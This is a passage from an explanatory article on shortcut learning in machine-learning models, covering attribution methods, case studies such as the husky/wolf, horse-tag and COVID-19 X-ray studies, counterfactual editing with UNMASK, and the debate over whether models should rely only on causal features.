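Their method, integrated gradients, measures the gradient all the way from the baseline to the input. For an input *x*, a baseline *x*′ and a model *F*, the attribution to feature *i* is:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As the fraction α goes from 0 to 1, all the features change together in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the formula multiplies it by the feature's total change. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5 and the change is 2, so *x* gets an attribution of 1, which is the full rise in the output. In the linear hospital example, the gradient is constant, so the formula gives 0.60 and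 0.15 again. For a real network, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 evaluations of the gradient.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the method with axioms because they could not find an experiment that separates a faulty attribution method from a faulty model. Erasing the highest-scoring pixels, for instance, may change the output only because the network was never trained on images with holes in them. Their axioms are conditions that any sensible method should meet. The attributions should add up to the difference between the two outputs. A feature that has no effect on the model's output should get zero. Two networks that always give the same outputs should get the same attributions, however differently they work inside. Integrated gradients is the only method of its type that meets these conditions and two more, on linearity and symmetry.

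The restriction to one type matters because different types of method can divide credit differently. Integrated gradients follows a single straight path from baseline to input, whereas the Shapley method switches features one at a time and averages over every possible order. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is always the smaller along the straight path. The Shapley method gives each number half, because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that mathematicians have since derived integrated gradients from several other sets of axioms, but that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

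The choice of baseline can matter even more for a developer looking for shortcuts. If the baseline in the hospital example were a film from A with clear lungs, the marker would be the same in both films and get an attribution of zero, while the shadow would get the entire difference of 0.15. The arithmetic is correct with either baseline, but this one hides the shortcut. With a black image, the usual baseline for photographs, the same formula gives an attribution of zero to any pixel that is already black, so it would miss a black mark however much the model relied on it.

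### Snow, a photographer's tag and COVID-19

In a well-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from a neural network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

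The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. They first saw ten photographs with the model's predictions, two of which were wrong, one for a wolf without snow and one for a husky with snow. They then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, which approximates the model around one input with a simple linear model. The explanations showed the parts of each photograph that most influenced the prediction.

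| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half the students had thought of snow from the predictions alone, though all of them also had other guesses. The explanations seem to have made students confident in what had been one guess among several. However, the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so the second look may account for part of the change.

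In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They compared two models trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other an older kind of image classifier, and both recognised horses very well by the standards of the time. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through a model and divides it among the pixels. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

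Sundararajan and colleagues criticise layer-wise relevance propagation because it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. But the horse finding doesn't depend on the method's heatmaps alone. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell significantly, while the deep network's score hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

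Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, so the researchers also developed a way to sort them, called spectral relevance analysis. It computes a heatmap for every picture in a class, clusters similar heatmaps, and leaves a person to inspect each cluster. For the older classifier's horses it produced four clusters:

- a horse and its rider
- a tag on an upright picture
- a tag on a wide picture
- hurdles and other riding equipment

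The researchers already knew about the tag by then, but through the clustering they discovered that the deep network used padding to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepted only square images, so they had padded the others at the edges, and on pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. Nobody had noticed this when looking through the heatmaps by hand, but changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

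The problem became more widespread in medicine during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many early models learned from X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and of other patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model from 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly figures from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 X-rays from the NIH without the disease. They built a second dataset from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain, with 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays and 96,270 others.

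The models trained on the first dataset did well on new films from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish films. Models trained on the Spanish films also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the sick and healthy patients in the Spanish films came from the same region. The researchers tested other explanations, but simpler models showed the same drop, and so did models tested only on COVID-19 films in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The second result makes it unlikely that the Spanish cases were just harder to see.

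Heatmaps then suggested which features the models were using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, as well as arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped side markers between films, a marker typical of the COVID-19 films raised the predicted odds of the disease, and a marker typical of the other films lowered them. Both effects were larger than those of swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the film, which imitates a difference in how the patients were positioned, also raised the predicted odds.

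These results strengthen the case for checking which features a model uses, because some of the shortcuts could still work in a test at another hospital. Patient positioning differed between sick and healthy patients in a similar way in both datasets. Neural networks could also identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in either dataset, so a model could use these wherever they correlated with the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They infer this from the half of the performance that disappeared and the shortcuts that might explain some of the rest, so the exact share remains uncertain.

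Later work supports the general finding. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a systematic review that found a lack of clinically usable imaging models a year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that test a dataset for particular shortcuts. The networks could tell COVID-19 X-rays from others by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts, such as positioning.

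### Ranking images by their spurious cues

A heatmap shows where a model found its evidence in one image, but not how much accuracy the model would lose without it. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, turn feature inspection into a number by sorting the images in each class according to how strongly they show spurious cues. The method has five steps:

1. Take a network that has had adversarial training, as Barlow does.
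2. For each class, pick the five internal features that contribute most to the network's score for that class.
3. Show people the images that activate each feature most, with heatmaps, and ask whether the feature is core or spurious for the class.
4. Score every image in the class by how strongly it activates the spurious features.
5. Compare a model's accuracy on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images.

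The score in the fourth step is called spuriosity. If *S*(*c*) is the set of spurious features for class *c*, *r*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the activation of feature *i* on image *x*, and μ<sub>ic</sub> and σ<sub>ic</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of that activation within the class, then:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x,c)=\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i\in S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

Suppose otters have two spurious features, water and reeds. A photograph that is two standard deviations above the otter average for water and one above it for reeds has a spuriosity of 1.5. If a model recognises the otter in nine of the ten photographs with the highest spuriosity but only six of the ten with the lowest, which may show otters on dry land, its spurious gap is 30 percentage points. People have to judge each feature separately for each class. For example, one feature in the study responds to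 flowers, which are core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies.

Moayeri and colleagues applied this to all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. People judged 5,000 class-feature pairs and found 630 spurious ones, in 357 classes. The researchers then measured the gap for 89 models, using the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images in each of those classes. All 89 models were less accurate overall when the spurious cues were absent. With ten images at each end, a single mistake changes the accuracy for one class by 10 percentage points, so the average gap over the 357 classes is much more reliable than the gap for any one class.

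A class with a large gap in one model also tended to have a large gap in others. Moayeri and colleagues take this to mean that the training data matter far more than the training method. Another possible explanation is that the lowest-ranked images in some classes are hard for every model for reasons unrelated to the cue. An otter on land might be partly hidden, for example. The ranking comes from one network's features and the gap from another's errors, so the gap alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

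In some classes, models instead did worse when the cue was present. This can happen when the cue is linked even more strongly to a different class. Many of the images involved had the wrong label or contained several objects, so the ranking also helps find faulty labels.

The rankings can reveal cues that a dataset's creators did not intend. On CelebA's hair-colour task, where the intended spurious attribute is gender, Moayeri and colleagues found features for brown hair that responded to faces, and the top-ranked images showed people with brown skin. A model that relied on such a feature would probably do badly on people with brown skin and blond hair. To reduce such gaps, the researchers retrain only a model's last layer on low-ranked images. On ImageNet, this narrowed the gap with little loss of accuracy. The method requires people to judge the features first but, unlike the last-layer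 retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues, does not require a label for the spurious attribute on each image.

### Sound, image regions and X-ray diffraction

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extend these methods to audio and try to reduce the work of reading explanations one at a time. They turn explanations of individual clips into a short list of words for each class. To do this, they divide a clip into segments of a tenth of a second, silence different combinations, and record how the classifier's output changes. A second model uses these results to estimate how important each segment is. They keep roughly the most important tenth of the clip, and six audio-language models describe what it contains. A language model then condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into five concepts per class. A concept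 stays on the list only if it comes from descriptions by at least three of the six audio-language models.

To test this, they trained classifiers on clips in which the target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They counted a shortcut as learned if the average of recall on the target class and recall on the rest fell significantly on clips without the second sound.

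| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Only "continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts, and the method identified three of them. For the fourth, wind in the bird clips, it produced only a vague description, although a developer could recognise the wind by listening to the clips. The dog classifier had not learned to use clocks, and the method correctly did not report them. It also did not report the accompanying sound for any of five comparison classifiers, whose training clips did not contain it.

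The absence of false alarms is only limited evidence for the method, because the researchers had chosen the accompanying sounds and knew which words to look for. The lists also contained "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for dogs, which Bolaños and colleagues attributed to errors by the audio models. "Beep" probably came from music that the method had cut short. A developer who did not already suspect a shortcut would have to investigate each of these words.

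For images, the difficulty is that a shortcut may appear in different places in different pictures, so that an average heatmap blurs it. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compare three models on each image. In the hospital example, one would be the pneumonia model under examination. Another would learn to identify the hospital, and a third would learn to detect pneumonia from films balanced between the hospitals. The method divides each film into a grid and ranks the squares by their attribution in each model. If *u*, *v* and *w* are the rankings for the examined model, the hospital model and the balanced model, the shortcut score is:

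$$\rho=\operatorname{corr}\!\left(r_{u\mid w},\,r_{v\mid w}\right)$$

Here *r*<sub>u|w</sub> is what remains of *u* after subtracting its linear prediction from *w*, and *r*<sub>v|w</sub> is the same for *v*. A high score means the examined model and the hospital model emphasise the same regions even after allowing for the regions that a less biased pneumonia model would use. This comparison would fill a gap in the evidence of Zech and colleagues, whose heatmaps of the metal token came only from the network that identified hospitals.

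The method then breaks the score down by square and clusters the films using both the resulting maps and similar maps for regions relevant to the task. In tests on five image datasets, Achara and colleagues found that a single dataset could contain several distinct patterns, with different error rates. Weakening the shortcut regions inside the network while strengthening the task regions generally reduced differences in performance between groups. But a developer has to name the attribute in advance, since one of the three models must learn to predict it. High scores on the maps are also ambiguous, because a square can score highly whether both models give it more weight than expected or both give it less.

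A study of X-ray diffraction is a clear example of two models that are right for different reasons. Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published it in *Communications Materials* in October 2026, and the news site Radar Digital described it in *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*. Two neural networks used the pattern of X-rays scattered by a titanium alloy to estimate how much of the alloy was in each of two crystal forms. Both had first learned from ImageNet photographs, and one had also learned from simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers then trained both on the same 250 experimental patterns.

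The two networks were similarly accurate in ordinary tests, so accuracy gave little basis for choosing between them. Attention maps and robustness tests showed that the network trained on simulated physics used Bragg reflections, the peaks that the crystal structure produces, while the other used background texture and pixel noise. This suggests that training on simulated physics can help a network learn the physical signal.

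## The view that only changing the input proves reliance

Heatmaps led Lapuschkin and colleagues to suspect the source tag and DeGrave and colleagues to suspect the side markers, but the convincing evidence came when they moved these marks between images and the models' outputs changed. Some researchers hold that only changing the input in this way proves reliance. Reliance means that the output responds to a change in one feature, so the direct test is to change that feature.

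On this view, errors and attributions are observations that can suggest which change to the input to test, but can't replace the test. Suppose a pneumonia model makes more mistakes on films that show heart monitor cables. The cables may mislead it, or the patients' other illnesses may, since patients on a monitor tend to be sicker. Removing only the cables from a film would separate the two explanations. A heatmap is also ambiguous, because it marks a place and a place has many properties. A highlight over the shoulder could reflect a marker, the patient's posture or the brightness of the film. Some attribution methods, including LIME, alter the input many times, but they usually blank out a whole region, which removes all its properties together.

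### Editing one sentence of a pair

A counterfactual edit changes one feature of an input and leaves the correct label as it was. Text suits the method well, since a person can reword a sentence and check that the answer should stay the same. Much of the research uses natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In MNLI, a large collection of such pairs, the word "never" is more common in contradictions than elsewhere. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model relies on it:

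| | First sentence | Second sentence | Correct label | Model's probability of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The museum opens only at weekends. | The museum never opens on Tuesdays. | Entailment | 0.62 |
| Edited | The museum opens only at weekends. | The museum is closed on Tuesdays. | Entailment | 0.21 |

The first sentence implies the second in both rows, so a model that relied only on meaning would give nearly the same probability for both. Removing "never" lowers this model's probability by 41 percentage points. A single pair is weak evidence, because the shift may come from something odd in the new wording, so developers average the shift over many pairs.

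Researchers first did this work by hand or with templates. HANS, which McCoy and colleagues published in 2019, is a test set of sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. In half of the pairs, the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. For example, "The nurse thanked the pilot" doesn't imply "The pilot thanked the nurse". A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment gets only about 50% right. HANS uses new pairs instead of edited ones, but it serves the same purpose because it includes cases where the shortcut and the meaning lead to different answers.

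Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in 2020. To build them, experts make small changes to existing test examples, and these changes usually do change the correct label. Replacing "never opens" with "opens" in the museum pair would turn entailment into contradiction, and a model that kept its old answer would be ignoring a core feature. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published the same year, is a broader toolkit for testing language models. Some of its tests change something that should not affect the answer, such as a name, and others make a change that should push the answer in a known direction. All three methods depend on a person to think of the feature that might matter.

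### How UNMASK tests a suspected pattern

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the whole process, from suspecting a shortcut to fixing it. They tested it mainly on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models they trained on MNLI. Earlier research had already established some of the shortcuts each model uses, so they could partly check their results against known shortcuts.

A language model first reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. It must write each pattern as short code that returns true or false for any input, such as code that checks whether the second sentence contains "never". A second language model checks whether the code matches the pattern's description, and the first rewrites the code if it doesn't. The method then merges patterns that have similar descriptions and mostly pick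 out the same examples.

Next come the statistics. The method runs every test on a sample of 5,000 training examples and splits the results into two separate sets. In the first set, it looks for patterns whose association with a label is too strong to be a likely accident. It measures the association by the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a label *y* when a pattern *b* is present with the odds when it is absent:

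$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{P(y\mid b)\,/\,\big(1-P(y\mid b)\big)}{P(y\mid \text{not } b)\,/\,\big(1-P(y\mid \text{not } b)\big)}$$

The word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction in MNLI. If a third of the pairs without "never" were contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it would be. Since the method makes many comparisons, it uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the patterns it keeps. This is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of any false alarm at all. A pattern must then pass the test again on the second set of examples. The method also drops patterns so common within a label that they may be part of the label's definition.

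An odds ratio describes the data, but a model trained on that data may not have learned the association. The third stage therefore begins with a quick screen of the model's behaviour. It counts how often the model predicts the usual label for examples where the pattern is present but that label is wrong. In the hospital example, these are the healthy patients with A's marker. The marker model predicts pneumonia for all of them and for none of the healthy patients with B's marker, whereas the lung model predicts it for 15% of each group. Every such prediction is a mistake, so the screen is a form of error analysis. Ravuru and Srivastava use it only to choose which patterns to edit, because something that accompanies the pattern could also explain the mistakes.

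For the edits, GPT-4o rewrites an example so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays. The pattern's own code confirms that it has gone. A language model from another developer, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the label still holds, and if it rejects the edit, GPT-4o tries again with a record of its failed attempts. For *n* accepted edits, where *x*<sub>j</sub> is an original and *x*<sub>j</sub>′ its edited version, the average shift in the model's probability for the associated label is:

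$$\overline{\Delta p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\,p(y\mid x_j')-p(y\mid x_j)\,\big]$$

The method counts a pattern as used if this average falls by more than a set threshold (3 percentage points on MNLI) and the fall is statistically significant. For the marker model, swapping A's marker for B's would give a shift of −100 points.

### What UNMASK found

| Training data | Model | Candidate patterns tested | Patterns the model used |
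|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | BERT | 5 | 0 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | BERT | 8 | 0 |

On MNLI, the method rediscovered two well-known shortcuts, shared words as a sign of entailment and negation as a sign of contradiction. RoBERTa was unaffected by three contradiction patterns that BERT relied on, and this held in all three training runs. This difference is the best argument for editing inputs, because both models learned from the same data and counting patterns in that data could not have revealed it. A strong association in the data also doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second had an odds ratio of 10.01 for contradiction, but removing that pattern affected neither model enough to count as reliance, perhaps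 because many of those pairs are obvious contradictions even after the rewording.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the same true-or-false tests to group the training data, so nobody had to label the groups. The repair that helped BERT most on HANS combines the main model with a small one that sees only the patterns, so the main model gains less from learning them. It also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.58 points to 65.0%, from barely above guessing. RoBERTa, which already scored 74.5%, gained only 4.08 points. HANS is separate from the method's own edits, so BERT's gain is independent evidence that the patterns mattered, though its HANS score varied by several points between training runs.

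The best repair depended on the task. Last-layer retraining did not help on HANS but worked best on CivilComments, where it raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. That is about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with groups labelled by hand. CivilComments is a collection of online comments, and a model trained on it can learn to treat mentions of groups such as Muslims or women as a sign of toxicity.

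It is less clear how much the edits contributed to this improvement. On CivilComments, all ten patterns passed when the method removed them together with any others in the same comment, but one failed for BERT when removed alone. Leaving that pattern out raised worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining from 70.7% to 71.8%, less than the typical variation between runs. For three other repairs, it changed the result by less than half a point. The edits showed which patterns the model used, but a developer who skipped them would have ended up with almost the same repaired model.

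The sentiment results are the method's check against false alarms. Words in the reviews had average odds ratios of about 5, but removing them shifted BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because a word such as "wonderful" is a feature that a sentiment model should use, not a spurious one. However, the test shows only that BERT did not depend on the particular words removed. BERT may still rely on sentiment words, because an edit must preserve the sentiment. GPT-4o may therefore have replaced "wonderful" with another word of praise, and most reviews contain several anyway. The test also covers only one model and one training run.

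### Sentence structure as a cue to subject matter

Sometimes the suspected feature is an abstract property of the text, so there is no single word to delete. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models use sentence structure, defined as a sequence of parts of speech, as a cue to subject matter. "Where is Paris located?" has the structure adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions about countries often have that structure, a model may answer "France" to anything that shares it. In the paper's opening example, a model still answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

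To test this in a controlled setting, they trained the open OLMo-2 models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 21,606 statements about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own sentence structure. The wording was deliberately vague, with phrases such as "a fundamental association", so that no word such as "located" would reveal the topic.

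They then used five versions of the prompts. One kept the exact wording, and three others kept the structure but replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech. The fifth paraphrased the prompt, keeping the meaning but changing the structure. Each cell below gives the share of correct answers when the prompt used the structure for its own type of fact, followed by the share when it used the structure for an unrelated type.

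| Version of the prompt | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Antonyms barely reduced accuracy, so the models' answers depended little on what the linking words meant. A borrowed structure cut accuracy roughly in half, which should not have happened if the models had only memorised which names go together. Unfamiliar phrasing alone could explain much of that fall in the smallest model, which did nearly as badly on paraphrases. It does not explain the fall well in the largest model, which scored 0.84 on a paraphrase but 0.40 on a borrowed structure.

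Random words, however, brought all three models down to 0.24 or less, so the Paris example is not typical of the controlled results. The wording was also vague, so the models had little except structure to indicate which fact to supply. The experiment therefore shows that a model will learn this shortcut when the training data reward it, but not how often ordinary training data reward it.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they had not trained themselves and found more mixed evidence. On judging the sentiment of tweets, with synonyms in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2's score fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the prompt used the structure of another task. Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model from Meta, scored 0.33 both times. On a set of sentence pairs, OLMo-2's score fell from 0.61 to 0.46, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

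### Shape, texture and detail in images

Photographs are harder to edit than sentences because shape, texture and fine detail occupy the same pixels. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University separated the three in a study published in *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 neural networks. Some pictures became solid black silhouettes, and some became patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. Others were filled with many small copies of the object, which kept its inner detail but removed the overall outline.

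None of the networks fully matched the human pattern of results across all conditions, and they consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. The networks differed widely in design and training, so the weakness can't be specific to one model. But texture is still a core feature rather than a spurious one, since fur belongs to a cat as much as its outline does. The finding is about which core features a network relies on, and it matters when one of them is missing, as when fog hides a car's surface.

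The result revives an old dispute about what such networks use, in which the answer has depended on the kind of edit. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture; increasing shape bias improves* (2018) proposed that texture matters more than overall shape to convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time. The evidence came from pictures that set the two against each other, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reports that its researchers and colleagues in Trento found conceptual and methodological weaknesses in that experiment. They suppressed one feature at a time instead. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) gives the resulting accuracy for people and for ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network:

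| Feature suppressed | People | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 0.965 | 0.832 |
| Local shape | 0.763 | 0.276 |
| Texture | 0.979 | 0.795 |

Removing local shape, meaning the form of small parts and edges, hurt ResNet50's performance far more than removing texture did. This result contradicts the idea that the network depends mainly on texture, but fits the *iScience* finding quite well. A network that keeps most of its accuracy without the overall shape probably makes little use of it, and would perform poorly given only the overall shape.

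The three kinds of edit measure different things. A hybrid picture shows which feature a network follows when two conflict, suppression shows how much worse the network does without a feature, and a silhouette shows how well it does with shape alone. Preference scores can also hide poor performance. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five leading networks named the category of the shape in 35% of trials with hybrid pictures and that of the texture in 27%, so they named neither in more than a third of trials. People got the shape right in 87% of trials, though the researchers had told them which feature to judge. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) measures how well 86 models use shape, rather than whether they prefer it to another feature.

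The *iScience* data come from tests of finished networks, so they can't show what different training would do. News coverage has sometimes gone further than the data allow. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that the researchers consider the gap structural and not a matter of data or scale. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes an alternative training schedule, modelled on how human sight develops. One version raised the share of shape-based choices on hybrid pictures to 83%, close to the 88% average for children aged four to six, but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. This result still measures a preference between two features and doesn't establish that the network could recognize a silhouette.

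### Where an edit can mislead

Changing only one feature is hard, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold every other property fixed. In the museum pair, for example, replacing "never opens" with "is closed" removes the negation, but it also leaves the two sentences with one fewer word in common. BERT treats shared words as a sign of entailment, so losing one could raise its probability of contradiction and hide part of the effect of "never". Swapping random patches, as DeGrave and colleagues did, is a useful safeguard because it shows how much the model reacts to any change of that size. A developer could do the same with text by rewording a part of the sentence unrelated to the suspected pattern.

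An edit may also change the correct answer by accident. When Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 edits that their method had accepted, the original label was still correct for 94. Suppose that each of the other six edits lowered a good model's probability for the old label from 1 to 0, as it should, and that the 94 valid edits had no effect. The average shift would be −6 points, which is statistically significant and twice the threshold on MNLI. This is the worst case, and faulty edits can't explain a large shift, but a pattern that barely passes might not have passed without them.

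Shortcuts that duplicate each other cause the opposite error. Suppose hospital A's films carry both a printed marker and a metal token, and a model predicts pneumonia if it finds either one. Removing only one doesn't change the prediction, so testing each separately would wrongly suggest that the model relies on neither. Removing both reveals the reliance but not how much each contributes. Ravuru and Srivastava usually remove all the known patterns in an example at once, so they describe the measured shift as an upper bound on any one pattern's contribution.

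Some edits also produce inputs that a model would never meet in use. Photographs used for training include few solid black cats, so a network may fail on a silhouette partly because the picture is strange. Spektrum's *Maschinelles Sehen* mentions that networks sometimes classified the altered pictures as crossword puzzles. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same concern about erasing pixels. Where possible, an edit should produce an input that could really occur. Swapping A's marker for B's makes a film look like any other film from B, while covering the marker with a black square makes it unlike anything in the training data. Developers can avoid artificial inputs by comparing real films with and without the marker, but those films also differ in other ways, which is the problem that editing was meant to solve.

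Even a perfect edit tests only a feature that a person or a model has already proposed. Kato and colleagues chose shape, texture and detail in advance, and Shaib and colleagues set out to study sentence structure. UNMASK widens the search by having a language model propose features, but each must be written as a true-or-false test on the text, which excludes shortcuts based on topic or style. On CivilComments, its patterns covered six of the eight identity groups that the dataset's creators had labelled, but missed "male" and "female".

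Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the proposal and statistics stages on RewardBench2, a set of better and worse answers to the same prompts that developers use to test models that score chatbot answers. They found that length and formatting often correlated with whether an answer was the better or worse one. They didn't test a model on edited inputs, so these findings describe the data and don't show that any model relies on those features. In the part of RewardBench2 that covers following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. They could not tell whether that part has no surface patterns or only patterns that their tests can't express.

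## The view that a model should use every predictive feature

Sceptics of removing non-causal features argue that a model should use every feature that helps it predict, even one that doesn't cause the outcome. They say that models restricted to causes do worse on real data, even in new conditions. A developer who finds that a model relies on a non-causal feature may want to remove it. The usual argument for doing so is that causes keep predicting the outcome when conditions change, while other correlations may fail.

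The dispute is about causal features in the strict sense, which excludes effects of the outcome, such as the shadow on the lung. Most of the evidence comes from tabular data about people, where causes are easier to identify than in images.

### The guarantee for causal features

In theory, causes are the safest features to use when nobody knows how conditions will change. Suppose that a fixed mechanism produces the outcome *Y* from its causes plus some random noise, and that the features *X* include all of those causes. The model that uses the causes with their true effects, whose parameters are θ<sub>causal</sub>, then solves this problem:

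$$\theta_{\text{causal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell\big(Y,f_\theta(X)\big)\big]$$

Here *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*X*) is the prediction of a model with parameters θ, and ℓ is again the loss. The set 𝒬 contains every distribution of data that could result from forcing the features to new values, however extreme, while the mechanism behind *Y* stays the same. 𝔼<sub>Q</sub> is the average over cases from one such distribution *Q*. The sup is the largest average loss across 𝒬, and the arg min gives the parameters that minimize it. Statisticians call this solution minimax. Group DRO applies the same idea to a short list of groups.

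A model that relies on causes does best against an opponent who can change any feature but not the mechanism that determines the outcome *Y*. If the model gives weight to an effect of *Y*, the opponent can change that effect as much as they like while *Y* stays the same, so the error can grow without limit. Changing a cause doesn't increase the error, because *Y* changes along with the prediction. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) notes that a causal model performs equally well under any such change to the features. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) explains that other worst-case methods cover only distributions within a chosen distance of the training data.

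However, the guarantee concerns the worst case, and a model that also uses effects of the outcome may be much more accurate in milder cases.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt accept the mathematics but doubt that real tabular data satisfies its assumptions. They tested causal features on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had several domains, such as regions of the United States, so they could train models on some domains and test them on both those domains and a new one.

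They sorted the features of each task into three nested sets, using published research and a doctor's advice. The causal set held only features that almost certainly affect the outcome and are unlikely to be affected by it. The arguably causal set added features that may be causes, including those that the outcome might also affect. The full set held every feature in the table.

| Task | What separates the domains | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
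|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | Body mass index | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Income | Region | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | Education | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | Region | 54 | 36 | 8 |

They trained 42,000 models with more than 20 learning methods, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed to exploit causal structure. In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new one, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal set also did at least as well as those that used the causal set in every task.

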